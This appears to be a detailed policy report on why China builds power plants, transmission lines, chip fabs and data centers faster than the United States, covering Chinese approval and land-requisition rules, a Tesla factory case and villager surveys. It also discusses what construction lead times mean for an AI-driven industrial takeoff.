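# How fast China builds power plants, transmission lines, chip fabs and data centers, and what that means for an AI takeoff

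## Background: how a build-out is measured and why its speed matters in a takeoff

China expands its electricity system faster than any other country. In 2025 it added 543 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity, around twice Germany's total, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). The United States added 53 GW that year, its biggest addition since 2002, according to *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics office. The American figure excludes rooftop solar and includes 15 GW of batteries, which Chinese statisticians count separately, but these differences are far too small to explain a ratio of ten to one. The ratio may fall below five to one in 2026. The Chinese business news service Yicai relayed an industry forecast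 of about 400 GW for China that year in *China to Quicken Power Buildout in Second Half*, and American developers planned 86 GW.

The contrast worries American AI companies because AI models run in data centers that consume enormous amounts of electricity. The journalists Yew and Wen (2026) report in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has warned of an "electron gap" with China. OpenAI has an interest in giving this warning, because it also wants quicker permission for new American power plants. Still, one can study whether China really builds faster and, if so, why. It is harder to determine whether the difference would matter if AI progress became explosive, with AI systems improving AI and machines building more machines.

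### The five stages of a project

How long a project takes depends heavily on when you start counting. Lead time is the span from first proposal to operation. Construction time is the part of that span after ground-breaking, and it can be much shorter than the part before. SunZia, an 885 km power line between New Mexico and Arizona, is an extreme case. According to the International Energy Agency's *Electricity Grids and Secure Energy Transitions* (2023), its developers needed 17 years to reach the start of construction, having struggled to obtain rights of way. The US Energy Information Administration expected the wind farm of the same name to start operating in 2026, about three years after work on the line was due to begin.

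A large project goes through five stages: a government or company plans it and someone finances it; public authorities approve it; the developer obtains the land or the right to cross it; contractors build it; and the grid operator connects it. The stages overlap, and their order varies by country.

Approval can take years when a route crosses many jurisdictions. Ultranet, a 340 km line in Germany, requires around 13,500 permits, according to the IEA. Projects can also be interrupted after approval. A referendum in Maine interrupted work on a line from Canada to New England in 2021, and a court overturned the result in 2023.

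Once a project has its permits, construction time depends mainly on when factories can deliver transformers, cables and other specialised equipment. Waiting times for such parts have nearly doubled since 2021, according to the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*. China has an advantage here, regardless of its approval rules, because it makes about 60% of the world's transformers, according to *China*, a case study by the international renewable-energy network REN21.

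Outsiders tend to overlook grid connection. In the American procedure, as Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) describes it, a developer files a request and joins a queue, and studies then establish what new lines or equipment the plant would require. If the project goes ahead after the studies, the developer and the grid company sign an interconnection agreement, without which the plant cannot connect. According to a summary of the laboratory's July 2026 update by the American Public Power Association, a trade group of utilities, the median project took well over three years to get from request to agreement in 2025, and more than five to reach operation. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), from Interconnection.fyi, a company that tracks the queues, gives a newer median of 4.8 years to operation, down from 5.5. Both medians to operation cover only completed projects. Of the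 capacity for which developers requested a connection between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and developers had withdrawn 75%.

Construction time alone is misleading. Suppose two countries each want a power plant for a new industrial district, and contractors in both need two years from ground-breaking to operation.

| Stage | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into a plan | 6 months | 1 year |
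| Approval | 6 months | 3 years |
| Land | 6 months | 2 years |
| Grid connection (studies and agreement, before ground-breaking) | 6 months | 2 years |
| Construction | 2 years | 2 years |
| **Lead time** | **4 years** | **10 years** |

Construction takes the same time in both places. If contractors in B built in half the time, the lead time would fall only from ten years to nine. Halving the time spent on the other four stages instead would cut it to six.

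Country B can still finish as many plants per year as A if its developers start enough projects each year, but it will have more projects in progress at once. When demand jumps without warning, A's extra plants arrive after four years and B's after ten, unless B has a stock of approved projects waiting. Lead time therefore matters more in a takeoff than in ordinary growth, which planners can anticipate.

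The IEA estimated that permitting and building a large overhead power line takes 5 to 13 years in advanced economies and significantly less in China. It attributed the difference primarily to centralised decision-making and to the priority Beijing gives to lines that connect eastern cities to wind and solar power in the north and west. This explanation is plausible, but the IEA did not test it against others. It also found shorter lead times in India, a democracy with active courts, so one-party rule is not necessary for building lines faster.

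### Capacity and output

A gigawatt measures a rate, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) measures an amount. A 1 GW plant at full power produces 1 GWh every hour, which would come to 8,760 GWh in a year if it never stopped or slowed. Real plants produce less, and the capacity factor expresses how much less:

capacity factor = electricity produced in a year (GWh) ÷ (capacity in GW × 8,760 hours)

Chinese statisticians express capacity factor in hours. In 2025 the country's plants of 6 megawatts and above ran for the equivalent of 3,119 hours at full power, according to Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026). Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives a capacity factor of about 36%. A data center that draws 1 GW day and night would therefore need nearly 3 GW of average Chinese plants to supply it.

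Output per gigawatt varies widely around the average. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but produced 22% of its electricity that year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). A gigawatt of wind or solar therefore produced a little under a third as much electricity as a gigawatt of everything else. This slightly understates what wind and solar can produce, because many of the new plants ran for only part of the year. Wind and solar accounted for 434 of the 543 GW that China added in 2025, so the total overstates how much the build-out added to the electricity supply.

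Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports that Chinese generating capacity grew 10.9% in the year to October 2026, while average running hours for January to October fell from 2,620 to 2,406. Together, these changes imply that output grew by only about 2%. By Yew and Wen's figures, China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025, a large lead but far short of ten to one.

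### Who plans, pays and builds in China

The central government issues five-year plans with targets for the economy and for particular industries. The current plan, the 15th, runs from 2026 to 2030 and includes a target of 1,500 GW of new generating capacity, according to Yew and Wen. That is an average of 300 GW a year, well below what China added in 2025. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, approves major investment projects and has counterparts in every province. The National Energy Administration (NEA), which is under the NDRC, plans the power sector and publishes its statistics, including most of the Chinese capacity figures above.

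Two state-owned companies run nearly all of the grid. China Southern Power Grid serves Guangdong, the export centre next to Hong Kong, and its southern neighbours. State Grid serves most of the rest of the country and builds most of the ultra-high-voltage (UHV) lines, which carry power over long distances at a minimum of 1,000 kilovolts for alternating current or 800 kilovolts for direct current. State Grid expects to invest 4 trillion yuan ($574 billion) between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years, according to the Henan government's *Nation's annual power use hits new milestone* (2026).

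State-owned generating companies, such as Huaneng and China Energy Investment, own a large share of the power plants. Much of the money comes from state-owned banks such as China Development Bank, whose job is to finance projects the government favours. So the state often owns the company that orders a transmission line, the contractor that builds it and the bank that finances it. Private firms have a larger role in solar panels and in data centers, such as those of Alibaba and Tencent.

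China's provinces, cities and counties rank below the central government, in that order. According to REN21, the central government sets the direction and plans the infrastructure, while provincial and local governments get projects built by streamlining permits and helping with land. County officials do much of the direct dealing with villages whose land a project needs. The Communist Party's higher levels appoint and promote the officials below them, which gives county and city leaders a reason to care about what their superiors reward. Local governments still don't obey in everything, and REN21 notes that local economic priorities can influence results even within a strong national plan.

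### Why delays could count in a takeoff

A takeoff is a period in which AI progress, and possibly economic growth, speeds up sharply because AI does the work of improving AI and building things. An industrial explosion is self-reinforcing growth in factories, robots and energy supply that starts once machines can do the physical work of building more machines. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, divides this growth into three stages. First, AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. Later, robots staff the factories that make robots. Finally, very small machines do the building, at a scale where production is much faster. Forethought expects the industrial explosion to begin after the rapid improvement of AI itself and to go more slowly, because a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system almost at once, whereas millions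 of robots take years to make.

Construction delays limit how quickly advances in software lead to more physical production. An AI system might design a better chip in a week, but the chip adds computing power only after a fab (a factory that makes semiconductor chips) has produced it, a data center has room for it and a power plant can supply it with electricity. The slowest step sets the pace, and at present that is often building the grid. The IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) gives 5 to 15 years for planning, permitting and completing new grid infrastructure, compared with 1 to 5 years for solar and wind projects and 1 to 3 years for data centers.

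These lead times are long compared with the growth rates that people discuss for an industrial explosion. In a research note that it calls rough, Forethought tentatively estimates that the stock of robots could at first double in about a year. At that rate, the stock would grow sixteenfold during the four-year lead time of the invented Country A, and about a thousandfold during the ten-year lead time of Country B. Unless both countries changed their procedures and cut lead times drastically, growth would be far slower than the estimate. Forethought acknowledges that regulation and other human bottlenecks may slow growth.

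Construction speed may not decide which country leads in an AI takeoff. If AI improves mainly through better software on existing chips, a country could pull far ahead before any new power plant opened. Electricity is also only one input. The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced American chips, and a country with spare power and too few chips gains little from more power. Governments in a hurry can also suspend their own rules, so a lead time that reflects peacetime permitting may be a poor guide to how fast the same country would build in a race. They could not remove equipment shortages by decree in the same way.

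### The kinds of evidence

Laws and regulations show which decisions a Chinese project needs, but not how long an office will take to make them or how often officials build before getting permission. Surveys of villagers who lost land show more of what happens in practice, but they depend on memory and on which villages researchers could reach. Statistical studies test whether local officials who deliver investment get promoted. It is hard to tell from these studies whether the investment caused the promotion, since the Party may send its most promising people to places that were going to grow anyway.

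Official capacity data are recent and cover the whole country. However, they show what exists, not when it was first proposed, and they come from the same government that sets the targets. Records of individual projects include dates, but companies announce a ground-breaking more readily than a first application, and projects abandoned before construction seldom appear. Datasets that compare countries measure China on the same scale as others but don't distinguish, for example, a mountain railway from a suburban one.

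Much of the evidence on AI data centers comes from company announcements, market reports and satellite images. A satellite image can show a finished hall and its cooling equipment, but not how many chips are inside or whether they are running. Growth models are the only way to reason about a takeoff in numbers, but they are the weakest evidence because nobody has yet observed an industrial explosion to check them against.

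## What the written rules require, from national plan to building permit

A company that plans a large project in China first has to find out whether the government must approve it. The State Council, the country's cabinet, lists the projects that need approval in a catalogue, *政府核准的投资项目目录（2016 年本）* (2016). For these projects, a public authority decides whether they may go ahead. Most other projects need only filing, which means that the company registers the project and the authority makes no decision. Officials still use the 2016 catalogue. For example, a list of restricted activities from the Development and Reform Commission of Xuchang, a city in Henan, takes its approval requirements from it (*发展改革领域市场准入负面清单（2025 年版）*, 2025).

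### Approval and filing

Both routes follow the *企业投资项目核准和备案管理条例* (2016), a State Council regulation on company investment that took effect in February 2017. To file a project, a company must use a government website before construction starts to submit its own details, the project's location, size, contents and total investment, and a declaration that the project complies with industrial policy. The filing is complete as soon as the authority has all of this.

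Approval takes more work. The company describes the project's use of resources and its effects on the environment, the economy and society. Officials then check whether the project endangers national security, fits the relevant plans and industrial policy, uses resources sensibly and avoids serious harm to the public interest. The NDRC's implementing rules, *企业投资项目核准和备案管理办法* (2017), bar officials from interfering with the company's judgement of the market, its financing or its choice of technology.

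Officials have 20 working days to decide after they accept an application. In complicated cases, or where they need to consult other agencies, the head of the office can add up to 40 more. If the office hires consultants to evaluate the project, their time does not count towards the limit. The NDRC's rules give the consultants 30 working days, plus up to 60 more for a complicated project. Officials can also convene an expert panel for especially important projects. The panel's time, normally no more than 30 working days, does not count either. A simple application should therefore take at most four weeks, while a complicated one could take 180 working days, or more than eight months, without anyone missing a deadline.

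Some of the rules prevent stalling. An office that receives an incomplete application has five working days to list everything that is missing; otherwise the application counts as accepted. Ministries and local governments that the office consults have seven working days to reply, and silence counts as consent. If the deciding office itself misses the final deadline, its officials risk disciplinary action, but the project is not automatically approved.

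### One UHV line, step by step

Suppose State Grid wants to build a UHV line from a windy inland province to the coast. The line must be in the national power plan before the approval process can begin, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. Whether to include the line in the plan is probably the most important decision, because it settles whether the central government wants the line. None of the time limits above applies to this decision.

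State Grid must also do a feasibility study of the route, the technology and the cost. Neither the regulation nor the NDRC's rules set a time limit for the study, so how long it takes depends on State Grid and its engineers.

Planning and land officials then check the proposed location through a site opinion and a land pre-review. Under the NDRC's 2017 rules, these were separate documents that accompanied the application, but officials have since merged them. In Yunnan, the provincial department issues the combined document for projects that national ministries approve, under its *云南省自然资源厅关于规划用地“多审合一、多证合一”改革工作的实施意见* (Yunnan Department of Natural Resources, 2020). The document only confirms that the project can proceed to the next step and does not give State Grid any land.

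The environmental assessment depends on how much harm a project is likely to do. Projects with little impact only need to register, those with moderate impact submit a form, and those with significant impact need a full report. Chambers notes that large power lines generally need the full report. State Grid has to consult experts, organisations and the public before submitting it, and must explain in writing whether and how it used their comments. The environmental authority then has 60 days to decide, compared with 30 for a form. State Grid's subsidiary in eastern Inner Mongolia published such a report for a 1,000 kV line in February 2026, before submitting it for approval, according to SMM's *State Grid Announces Pre-approval for Mengxi UHV Grid Extension Project* (2026).

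State Grid needs the environmental approval before it starts construction, but the NDRC's rules do not list it among the required application documents, so the two reviews can run at the same time.

The NDRC approves interprovincial lines of 500 kV and above. For UHV lines it also notifies the State Council, but needs no further approval from it. A line that stays within one province needs only provincial approval, even at 1,000 kV. Jiangxi's commission approved one such line, 299 km long, in 2026, as Power Line reports in *China's SGCC secures approval for 1,000 kV Ganjiang–Gannan UHVAC project*.

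After approval, State Grid still has to obtain sites for its substations, compensate people along the route and get permits for land it uses temporarily during construction. It has two years to start, which the NDRC can extend once by up to a year. Work can also follow quickly. SMM's *NDRC Approves Hami-Dunhuang Third 750 kV Transmission Line Project* (2026) describes a line between Xinjiang and Gansu that was planned for completion in March 2027, a year after its approval became public. That schedule is realistic only if engineers finished much of the preparation before the NDRC approved the line.

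### Who decides on other projects

The rules for power plants, fabs and data centers differ widely:

| Project | Route | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | Approval | State Council, after review by the NDRC |
| Coal plant | Approval | Province, within a national construction plan |
| Wind farm | Approval; filing in some provinces | Local government, within a national plan |
| Solar farm | Filing | No approval decision, but the province must include it in its annual plan |
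| Fab | Filing | No approval decision |
| Data center | Filing | No approval decision |

Provinces have approved coal plants since 2014. Solar farms moved from approval to filing the same year, but according to Chambers, a renewable project must be in the provincial energy authority's annual development plan before any approval or filing begins. A province can therefore block a solar farm by leaving it out of the plan, without formally refusing it.

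The catalogue does not list fabs or data centers, so they normally follow the filing route. Some specialised data centers might be an exception if they count as telecommunications infrastructure that affects information security, which needs a ministry's approval. A developer who files still needs land, an environmental assessment and building permits, and Xuchang's commission lists a separate review of energy use for investment projects. For a data center, whose main input is electricity, the energy review may be a bigger obstacle than the filing.

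A data center also needs a grid connection. Grid companies must propose a supply arrangement to a high-voltage customer within 10 working days, or 20 if the customer wants two separate sources of power, according to *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (Gao, Wang and Li, 2026), the print version of the Zhong Lun guide. These limits cover only the proposal, not the delivery of power, which will take much longer if the site needs a new substation.

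The central government can also close the filing route. When it published the 2016 catalogue, it prohibited local governments from registering new capacity in steel, aluminium, cement, flat glass and shipbuilding, industries that already had far too much. It also told officials not to give such projects land or environmental approval, and banned new credit for them. The government can thus block some projects under the same rules that let it approve favoured ones quickly. Beijing would not have to change the approval law to get many more fabs and data centers during a takeoff.

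### The construction-permit reform of 2018 and 2019

Besides getting the investment approved or filed, a developer needs planning and construction permits, which used to come from many different offices. In May 2018 the State Council started a pilot reform in 15 cities, including Shanghai, and in Zhejiang province. The reform was meant to halve approval time that year (Xinhua, *China to cut approval time for starting construction projects*, 2018).

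The national version followed in March 2019, when the General Office of the State Council issued *关于全面开展工程建设项目审批制度改革的实施意见* (2019). It set a target of 120 working days, or about five and a half months, for all government approvals from the initial application to the final inspection. The reform mainly covers buildings and urban infrastructure, so ordinary factories and data centers can benefit. It excludes major transport, water and energy projects, including UHV lines and large power plants.

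Officials sorted the permits into four stages: land and project approval, design, the construction permit, and the final inspection. In each stage, one lead department collects a single set of documents and has the other departments review them at the same time. Developers can complete the environmental assessment and the energy review at any point before construction starts, so neither holds up the earlier permits. In industrial parks, the government can assess environmental impact, earthquake risk and water supply once for the whole area, so each factory does not need a full study of its own.

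For some permits, officials also replaced prior checks with pledges. The authority publishes its requirements, the developer promises in writing to meet them, and the authority can issue the permit immediately. Inspectors check later, and if the developer has broken its promise, the authority must withdraw the permit and hold the developer responsible. The General Office limited this method to cases where officials can correct a violation afterwards without serious consequences. The method saves time, but inspectors find some mistakes only after a building is partly built.

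Some cities set stricter targets. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市深化工程建设项目审批制度改革实施方案* (2019) limits approval to 80 working days for government projects and 50 for ordinary private ones. The city reported meeting these limits in its pilot.

Others went further, promising that companies could start work on the day they received their land. Under Nanyang Municipal Government's *南阳市中心城区建设项目“拿地即开工”“交房即交证”审批改革实施方案(试行)* (2022), departments fix the building requirements in advance, the company prepares its designs before it has the land, and officials issue the permits together with the land contract. Under Chaozhou Natural Resources Bureau's *潮州市现代产业项目“拿地即开工”建设工程规划许可告知承诺实施方案（试行）* (2021), the planning office in Chaozhou, a city in Guangdong, grants its permit based on a pledge, but only to industrial projects that a city panel has selected.

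Same-day starts are less impressive than they sound because the design and review work happens before the land changes hands, and counting days from the land contract leaves it out. Companies hesitate to pay for detailed designs unless they are confident of getting the site, so the scheme suits those that have already reached an understanding with the local government.

### Tesla's Shanghai factory

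Tesla's first Chinese car factory is the best-known example of what local officials can do for a project they want. It is in Lingang, an industrial district on the edge of Shanghai.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2018 | Tesla signs an investment agreement with the district |
| 17 October 2018 | Tesla signs the land contract |
| 29 December 2018 | The construction permit takes effect |
| 7 January 2019 | Construction starts |
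| October 2019 | Tesla describes the factory as ready for production |
| December 2019 | Employees receive the first cars |
| 7 January 2020 | Customers receive the first cars |

The two 2018 contract dates come from the reporter 陈慧莹 (Chen Huiying) of the Shanghai news site Kankanews, the permit date from Teslarati, a website about Tesla, and the start and delivery dates from China Daily's *Tesla in Lin-gang Special Area* (2019). Construction began six months after the agreement, and the first deliveries to customers came 18 months after the agreement. When Tesla announced the factory, it expected to need about two years to start production.

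Shanghai's government started preparing for Tesla's factory before the company arrived and gave it unusual attention afterwards. The district had already started work on three roads and five waterways around the site, and had talked to the electricity, water, gas and telecommunications companies about supply. It then drew up a list of services specifically for Tesla. The city formed a task force for the project, according to *In Depth* (Caixin Global, 2019). Tesla paid less than half the average Shanghai price for industrial land, according to *Tesla Buys Discounted Land for Shanghai Gigafactory* (Liao, 2018). The first construction permit covered only two stages of the work, so builders may have been able to start before officials had reviewed the rest of the design.

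Tesla told investors in its *TSLA Update Letter 2019 3Q* (2019) that it had built the factory in 10 months. The factory still needed final government approvals at that point, according to *Tesla says its new Gigafactory in China is 'ready for production'* (Thorbecke, 2019), so even a favoured project had to wait for some paperwork at the end.

The Tesla case was far from typical. In January 2019, an official in Lingang said regulators were trying to cut Tesla's approval period from the usual 15 months to five, Caixin Global reported. If approvals had taken 15 months and everything else had stayed the same, the project would have taken about 28 months instead of 18. That would still be fast, but most of the difference between Tesla and an ordinary factory would come from approvals rather than construction.

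Lingang later moved quickly for Tesla again. Tesla obtained a construction permit for a battery factory there in May 2024, less than three months after signing an agreement, according to *Tesla secures major construction permit* (2024), an article from China's trade-promotion council, CCPIT. Officials expected builders to finish the factory in seven months, according to the Lin-gang Special Area administration. The first factory's speed was therefore not a one-time exception, but neither case shows how quickly a lesser-known company could build in a poorer city.

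The statutory time limits can badly understate the total wait. By the official's figure, a factory in Shanghai usually waited 15 months, far longer than the 20-working-day limit for investment approval. A developer needs many permits, each with its own time limit that starts only when the application is complete. Preparing each application takes time, and some permits depend on others. Power projects must also wait to enter a plan. The reform's 120 working days is a target, and it covers only the officials' share of the work.

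### Who can stop a Chinese project

Environmental officials have the strongest formal power to stop a project once it is in the plan. A developer that needs an environmental assessment report or form may not start construction without their approval. However, these officials belong to the same state that put the project in its plan, and they judge a report that the developer submitted. The legal texts don't show how often they refuse.

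The public has less power. Most approvals involve no hearing, according to Chambers, and people can comment mainly on land acquisition and environmental assessments. If a project could seriously affect the public, officials must seek opinions before approving it. The NDRC's rules let them skip this if other departments have already examined land, environmental damage, resettlement and "social stability risk", which in practice means the risk of protests. Residents may therefore influence a project by making officials fear unrest, even without a legal veto.

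People affected by a project can also request an administrative review of its approval or sue. Under China's Administrative Litigation Law, a lawsuit does not normally suspend the approval during the case. Judges may also declare an approval unlawful but leave it in force if cancelling it would seriously damage the public interest. A power line in the national plan would fit that exception well. Since the Communist Party also controls the appointment of judges, a court is very unlikely to stop a project that the central leadership wants, but more likely to stop a local project without such backing.

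Developers that skip approval face a stop order and a fine of 0.1% to 0.5% of the total investment. For the 7.2 billion yuan Jiangxi line, the fine would be 7 to 36 million yuan, too little to deter State Grid by itself. Officials can then have the structure demolished or let the developer complete the missing procedures, so enforcement depends heavily on whether the local government wants the project.

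### The American sequence

The United States has no single catalogue that determines who approves a project. Federal, state and local authorities each control part of it, and any of them can stop it by refusing approval.

Federal environmental review applies when a federal agency has to act, for example by issuing a permit or letting a power line cross federal land. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, projects with significant effects need an environmental impact statement. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took a median of 3.5 years, and those from 2024 a little over two years. These figures are not comparable to China's 60-day limit, because they include the time it takes to study the effects and write the statement, whereas the 60 days start when the developer submits a finished report.

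Congress set a two-year deadline for these statements in 2023, and in 2025 it allowed developers to pay a fee for a one-year deadline. Also in 2025, the Council withdrew its government-wide regulations and left agencies to write their own procedures. That same year, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about what a review must cover. These changes can shorten the federal part of the process, but they do not affect the states.

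In the United States, state utility commissions or similar bodies decide whether companies may build most large power lines. A line across three states may need three separate approvals, and a state that the line only passes through has little reason to agree. The federal energy regulator can overrule states only in limited circumstances. In China, the NDRC makes one decision for the whole line.

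Opponents then generally have up to six years to challenge a federal approval in court. A judge who finds the review inadequate can cancel the approval and make the agency repeat the work. American courts are independent of the government that wants the project, so developers and banks have to take this risk seriously. The 2025 ruling makes such challenges harder to win but does not prevent them.

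Power plants also have to wait in the connection queue, often for years. Since 2023, US federal rules have required grid operators to study requests in groups, give priority to projects that are ready and pay penalties for late studies. In China, grid companies must by law sign connection agreements that include a construction timetable. If a grid company cannot connect a wind or solar farm in time, the developer may build the link itself instead of waiting and later sell it to the grid company, according to Chambers. The NEA can also fine a grid company that causes losses by failing to connect a plant. The Chinese rules do not guarantee a quick connection.

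The American disadvantage is smaller for data centers. A data center on private land may need no federal environmental review, only local planning permission and a state air-pollution permit for its generators. Its developer can often start building within months. Long waits begin when a data center needs more electricity than the local grid can supply, because new lines and power plants have to go through the slower procedures.

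## Land: requisition law, surveys of villagers and cancelled projects

Nobody in China can own land privately, so even a company with every approval still has to get the right to use a site. Under the *Land Administration Law of the People's Republic of China*, as amended in 2019, the state owns urban land, and village collectives own most rural and suburban land. Farming households use plots of the collective's cultivated land under 30-year contracts, which the law extends by another 30 years when they expire.

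Most large projects outside the cities therefore depend on requisition, the state's compulsory taking of village-owned land, with compensation. Gao and colleagues explain that before a company can build a power plant on village farmland, the government must requisition the land, making it state land. The government then grants the right to use it through a tender, an auction or a public listing. For major energy projects that the state supports, it can also allocate the land without charging the usual price. In both cases the developer gets all its land from the government.

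Since 2020 villages have also been able to lease some land directly to companies. Under the implementing regulations China's State Council issued in 2021, the official plan must already set the land aside for industry or commerce. The city or county sets the planning conditions and can make the village revise its terms, so the government still controls what companies build there.

### How requisition works

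The 2019 amendment introduced a list of public interests that justify requisition. It includes government-organised energy, transport and telecommunications infrastructure, as well as military sites, public services and subsidised housing. Private fabs and data centers are not on the list, but local governments can requisition land for "large-scale development" if the province approves it and the land lies within the area planned for urban construction. They can create an industrial park this way and offer plots to chip makers or data-center companies.

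County governments run the procedure, which the law and the State Council's regulations set out in six steps:

1. The county announces the planned requisition for at least 10 working days. It owes nothing for crops or buildings that villagers hurriedly add after the announcement.
2. Officials record the land, houses and crops, and assess the risk of unrest with villagers taking part.
3. The county publishes a compensation plan for at least 30 days. If most members of the collective think the plan breaks the law, the county must hold a hearing.
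4. Officials sign agreements with the collective and the households, and set aside the full compensation.
5. The county applies for approval and reports any households that have not signed.
6. Within 15 working days of receiving the approval, the county announces it. It also issues a compensation decision for each household that has not signed.

The two notice periods add up to about six weeks. Nothing limits how long the survey, the negotiations or the higher government's review may take.

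The county cannot approve its own application. The State Council must approve any requisition that takes more than 35 hectares of cultivated land, more than 70 hectares of other land, or any "permanent prime farmland", and the province decides on the rest. Provinces generally have to designate at least 80% of their cultivated land as permanent prime farmland, and only major national projects that cannot reasonably avoid it may use it. Farmland protection could therefore slow a very rapid industrial expansion in the populated east, unless the central government relaxed it.

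A household that refuses to sign a compensation agreement cannot stop the project, because the county's compensation decision replaces the agreement. If the household still won't leave, the county orders it to hand over the land and then asks a court to enforce the order. This can be slow, because China's Administrative Enforcement Law generally makes the county wait until the household's time to challenge the order has run out, normally six months for a lawsuit. Officials with a deadline therefore have a strong reason to persuade the household, offer it more money or ignore the rules.

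The amendment also changed villagers' compensation, which the law had based on the land's farm output and capped at 30 times the value of an average year's harvest. Provinces now set a price for each zone that reflects location and demand as well as farming, and update it at least every three years. Villagers receive separate payments for houses and crops, and the government must contribute to their pensions. The law promises that their standard of living will not fall.

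The zone price is still an official price. Local governments set both the compensation for farmland and the reserve price at which they offer the land to developers, according to Gao and colleagues. Villagers have no right to the difference between the two, so local governments can either spend it or sell industrial land cheaply to attract investors. The same national law governs requisition in rich cities such as Guangzhou and Shenzhen, according to a research note for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2023).

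### Power lines

National law does not settle whether power lines require land requisition, according to Chambers. Substations go through the normal land procedures, but several provinces have their own rules for the towers and the corridor under the wires. Jiangsu, Henan, Hunan, Hebei and Gansu exempt overhead corridors from requisition and require the builder to make a one-time payment to affected rights-holders. Companies may still use this approach in provinces without such rules, though Chambers advises them to get written confirmation from the land authority first.

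The southern region of Guangxi has more explicit rules. Under its government's 2013 measures to promote grid construction (*广西壮族自治区电网建设促进办法*), the grid company does not requisition the corridor or pay for it. The company makes a single payment for the land under each tower, at a rate based on local requisition prices. This land extends only one metre beyond the exposed foundations.

Zhejiang's provincial legislature requires a similar payment for tower bases in its *浙江省电网设施建设保护和供用电秩序维护条例* (2014). The builder must also pay for existing trees and plants that it has to cut. Both sets of rules forbid new lines of 500 kV and above from crossing homes unless there is no alternative and the owners are compensated for losing their homes. So the only land Chinese grid companies generally pay for is the land under the towers, but they also have to pay for trees, crops and houses. Villagers keep the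 land under the wires and can farm it, but they may not build there or plant anything that endangers the line.

The exemption covers nearly all of the land along a line. If each tower base is a square 15 metres wide and the corridor is 100 metres wide with two towers per kilometre, the bases occupy 450 of the 100,000 square metres in each kilometre. The company therefore pays for less than 0.5% of the land.

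Compensation for the land is also small. A 2025 draft plan for grid projects from Minqing, a county in Fujian province (*闽清县电网建设场地征用及清理补偿实施方案*), sets it at 38,500 yuan per mu of cultivated land (a mu is a fifteenth of a hectare), or about 13,000 yuan ($1,900) for one of these tower bases. The 299 km line in Jiangxi from the previous section would have about 600 towers. At Minqing's rate, the land under them would cost around 8 million yuan, or 0.1% of the project's 7.2 billion yuan.

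Under Minqing's plan, the grid company signs a contract with each township, the lowest level of government. Township and village officials then measure the plots, count the trees, negotiate and sign agreements with villagers, and pay them. If the company's money is late, the township must advance it so that villagers get paid within three working days of signing.

For each large tower, the company pays the township 3,000 yuan for this work. Up to 900 yuan of that is a bonus for the officials involved, who receive all of it if they obtain the land on time and nothing if they complete less than 80%. The county ranks the townships every week, and if one stays in last place for two or three weeks, the county reprimands the leader responsible. The model contract for these payments forbids disclosing it to the villagers. Villagers who knew that the grid company was paying the officials to finish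 quickly would probably trust them less.

### What villagers report

The best evidence on how officials treat villagers in practice comes from before the 2019 amendment. In mid-2011 Landesa, an American organisation that promotes land rights for the rural poor, worked with Renmin University in Beijing and Michigan State University to survey 1,791 households in 17 provinces (Landesa, 2012). Those provinces are home to about three quarters of China's rural population.

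| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Villages that had lost land to non-agricultural projects since the late 1990s | 43.1% |
| Takings in which farmers received some compensation | 77.5% |
| Takings with compensation promised but not paid | 9.8% |
| Takings with compensation neither promised nor paid | 12.7% |
| Takings that involved forceful evictions | 17.8% |

Dissatisfied farmers outnumbered satisfied ones by two to one. Farmers who were paid received an average of 18,739 yuan per mu, while the authorities received an average of 778,000 yuan per mu for the land, over 40 times as much. The gap is smaller for power plants and factories, because the 778,000 yuan average comes mostly from commercial projects, for which developers pay far more.

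The previous year's survey by Landesa found takings in 37% of villages. In 60% of those villages, farmers were unhappy with the compensation. Officials had given no advance notice in 29% of cases, down from 46% earlier. *Securing Land Rights for Chinese Farmers*, which draws on an earlier survey of 1,962 farmers and other respondents in 17 provinces, concluded that people who lost land typically received little or no compensation. Treatment therefore seems to have been improving before the law changed, though from a very low level. Even so, *Farmers' satisfaction with compensations for farmland expropriation in China* called takings and compensation a major source of social conflict. That study, by Qu, Heerink and Xia, covered 450 households in three provinces and also predates the amendment.

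These surveys have weaknesses. Some farmers had to remember events from more than ten years earlier, and Landesa campaigns for stronger land rights. The published figures also don't separate land taken for power lines from land taken for shopping centres. But even if the true rate of forceful evictions were half what farmers reported, it would be far too high to dismiss as a few officials breaking the rules.

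The effect of the 2019 amendment is less clear. Minqing's official rate of 38,500 yuan per mu is about twice the 2011 average, but one county's rate is weak evidence, and incomes have risen a great deal since 2011.

China does face local opposition to land takings, although people often say it builds quickly because it has none. *Land takings and political trust in rural China* (2013) reports 187,000 "mass incidents", the official term for protests and other collective unrest, in 2010. More than 65% of them, or over 120,000, arose because farmers were angry about losing land on terms they considered unfair. These numbers come from Landesa, and the total is uncertain because the government no longer publishes its own count. But most of these farmers were protesting the terms of a taking, and officials can settle such disputes with money while construction continues.

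### Resettlement for the Three Gorges dam

The Chinese state moved about 1.3 million people for a single power project, the Three Gorges dam on the Yangtze, mostly because the reservoir would flood their homes. The dam has a capacity of 22.5 GW, so that is nearly 58,000 people per gigawatt. The original 1993 budget allotted about 40 billion of its 90 billion yuan to resettlement, or roughly 44%, compared with the 0.1% for tower land on the Jiangxi line.

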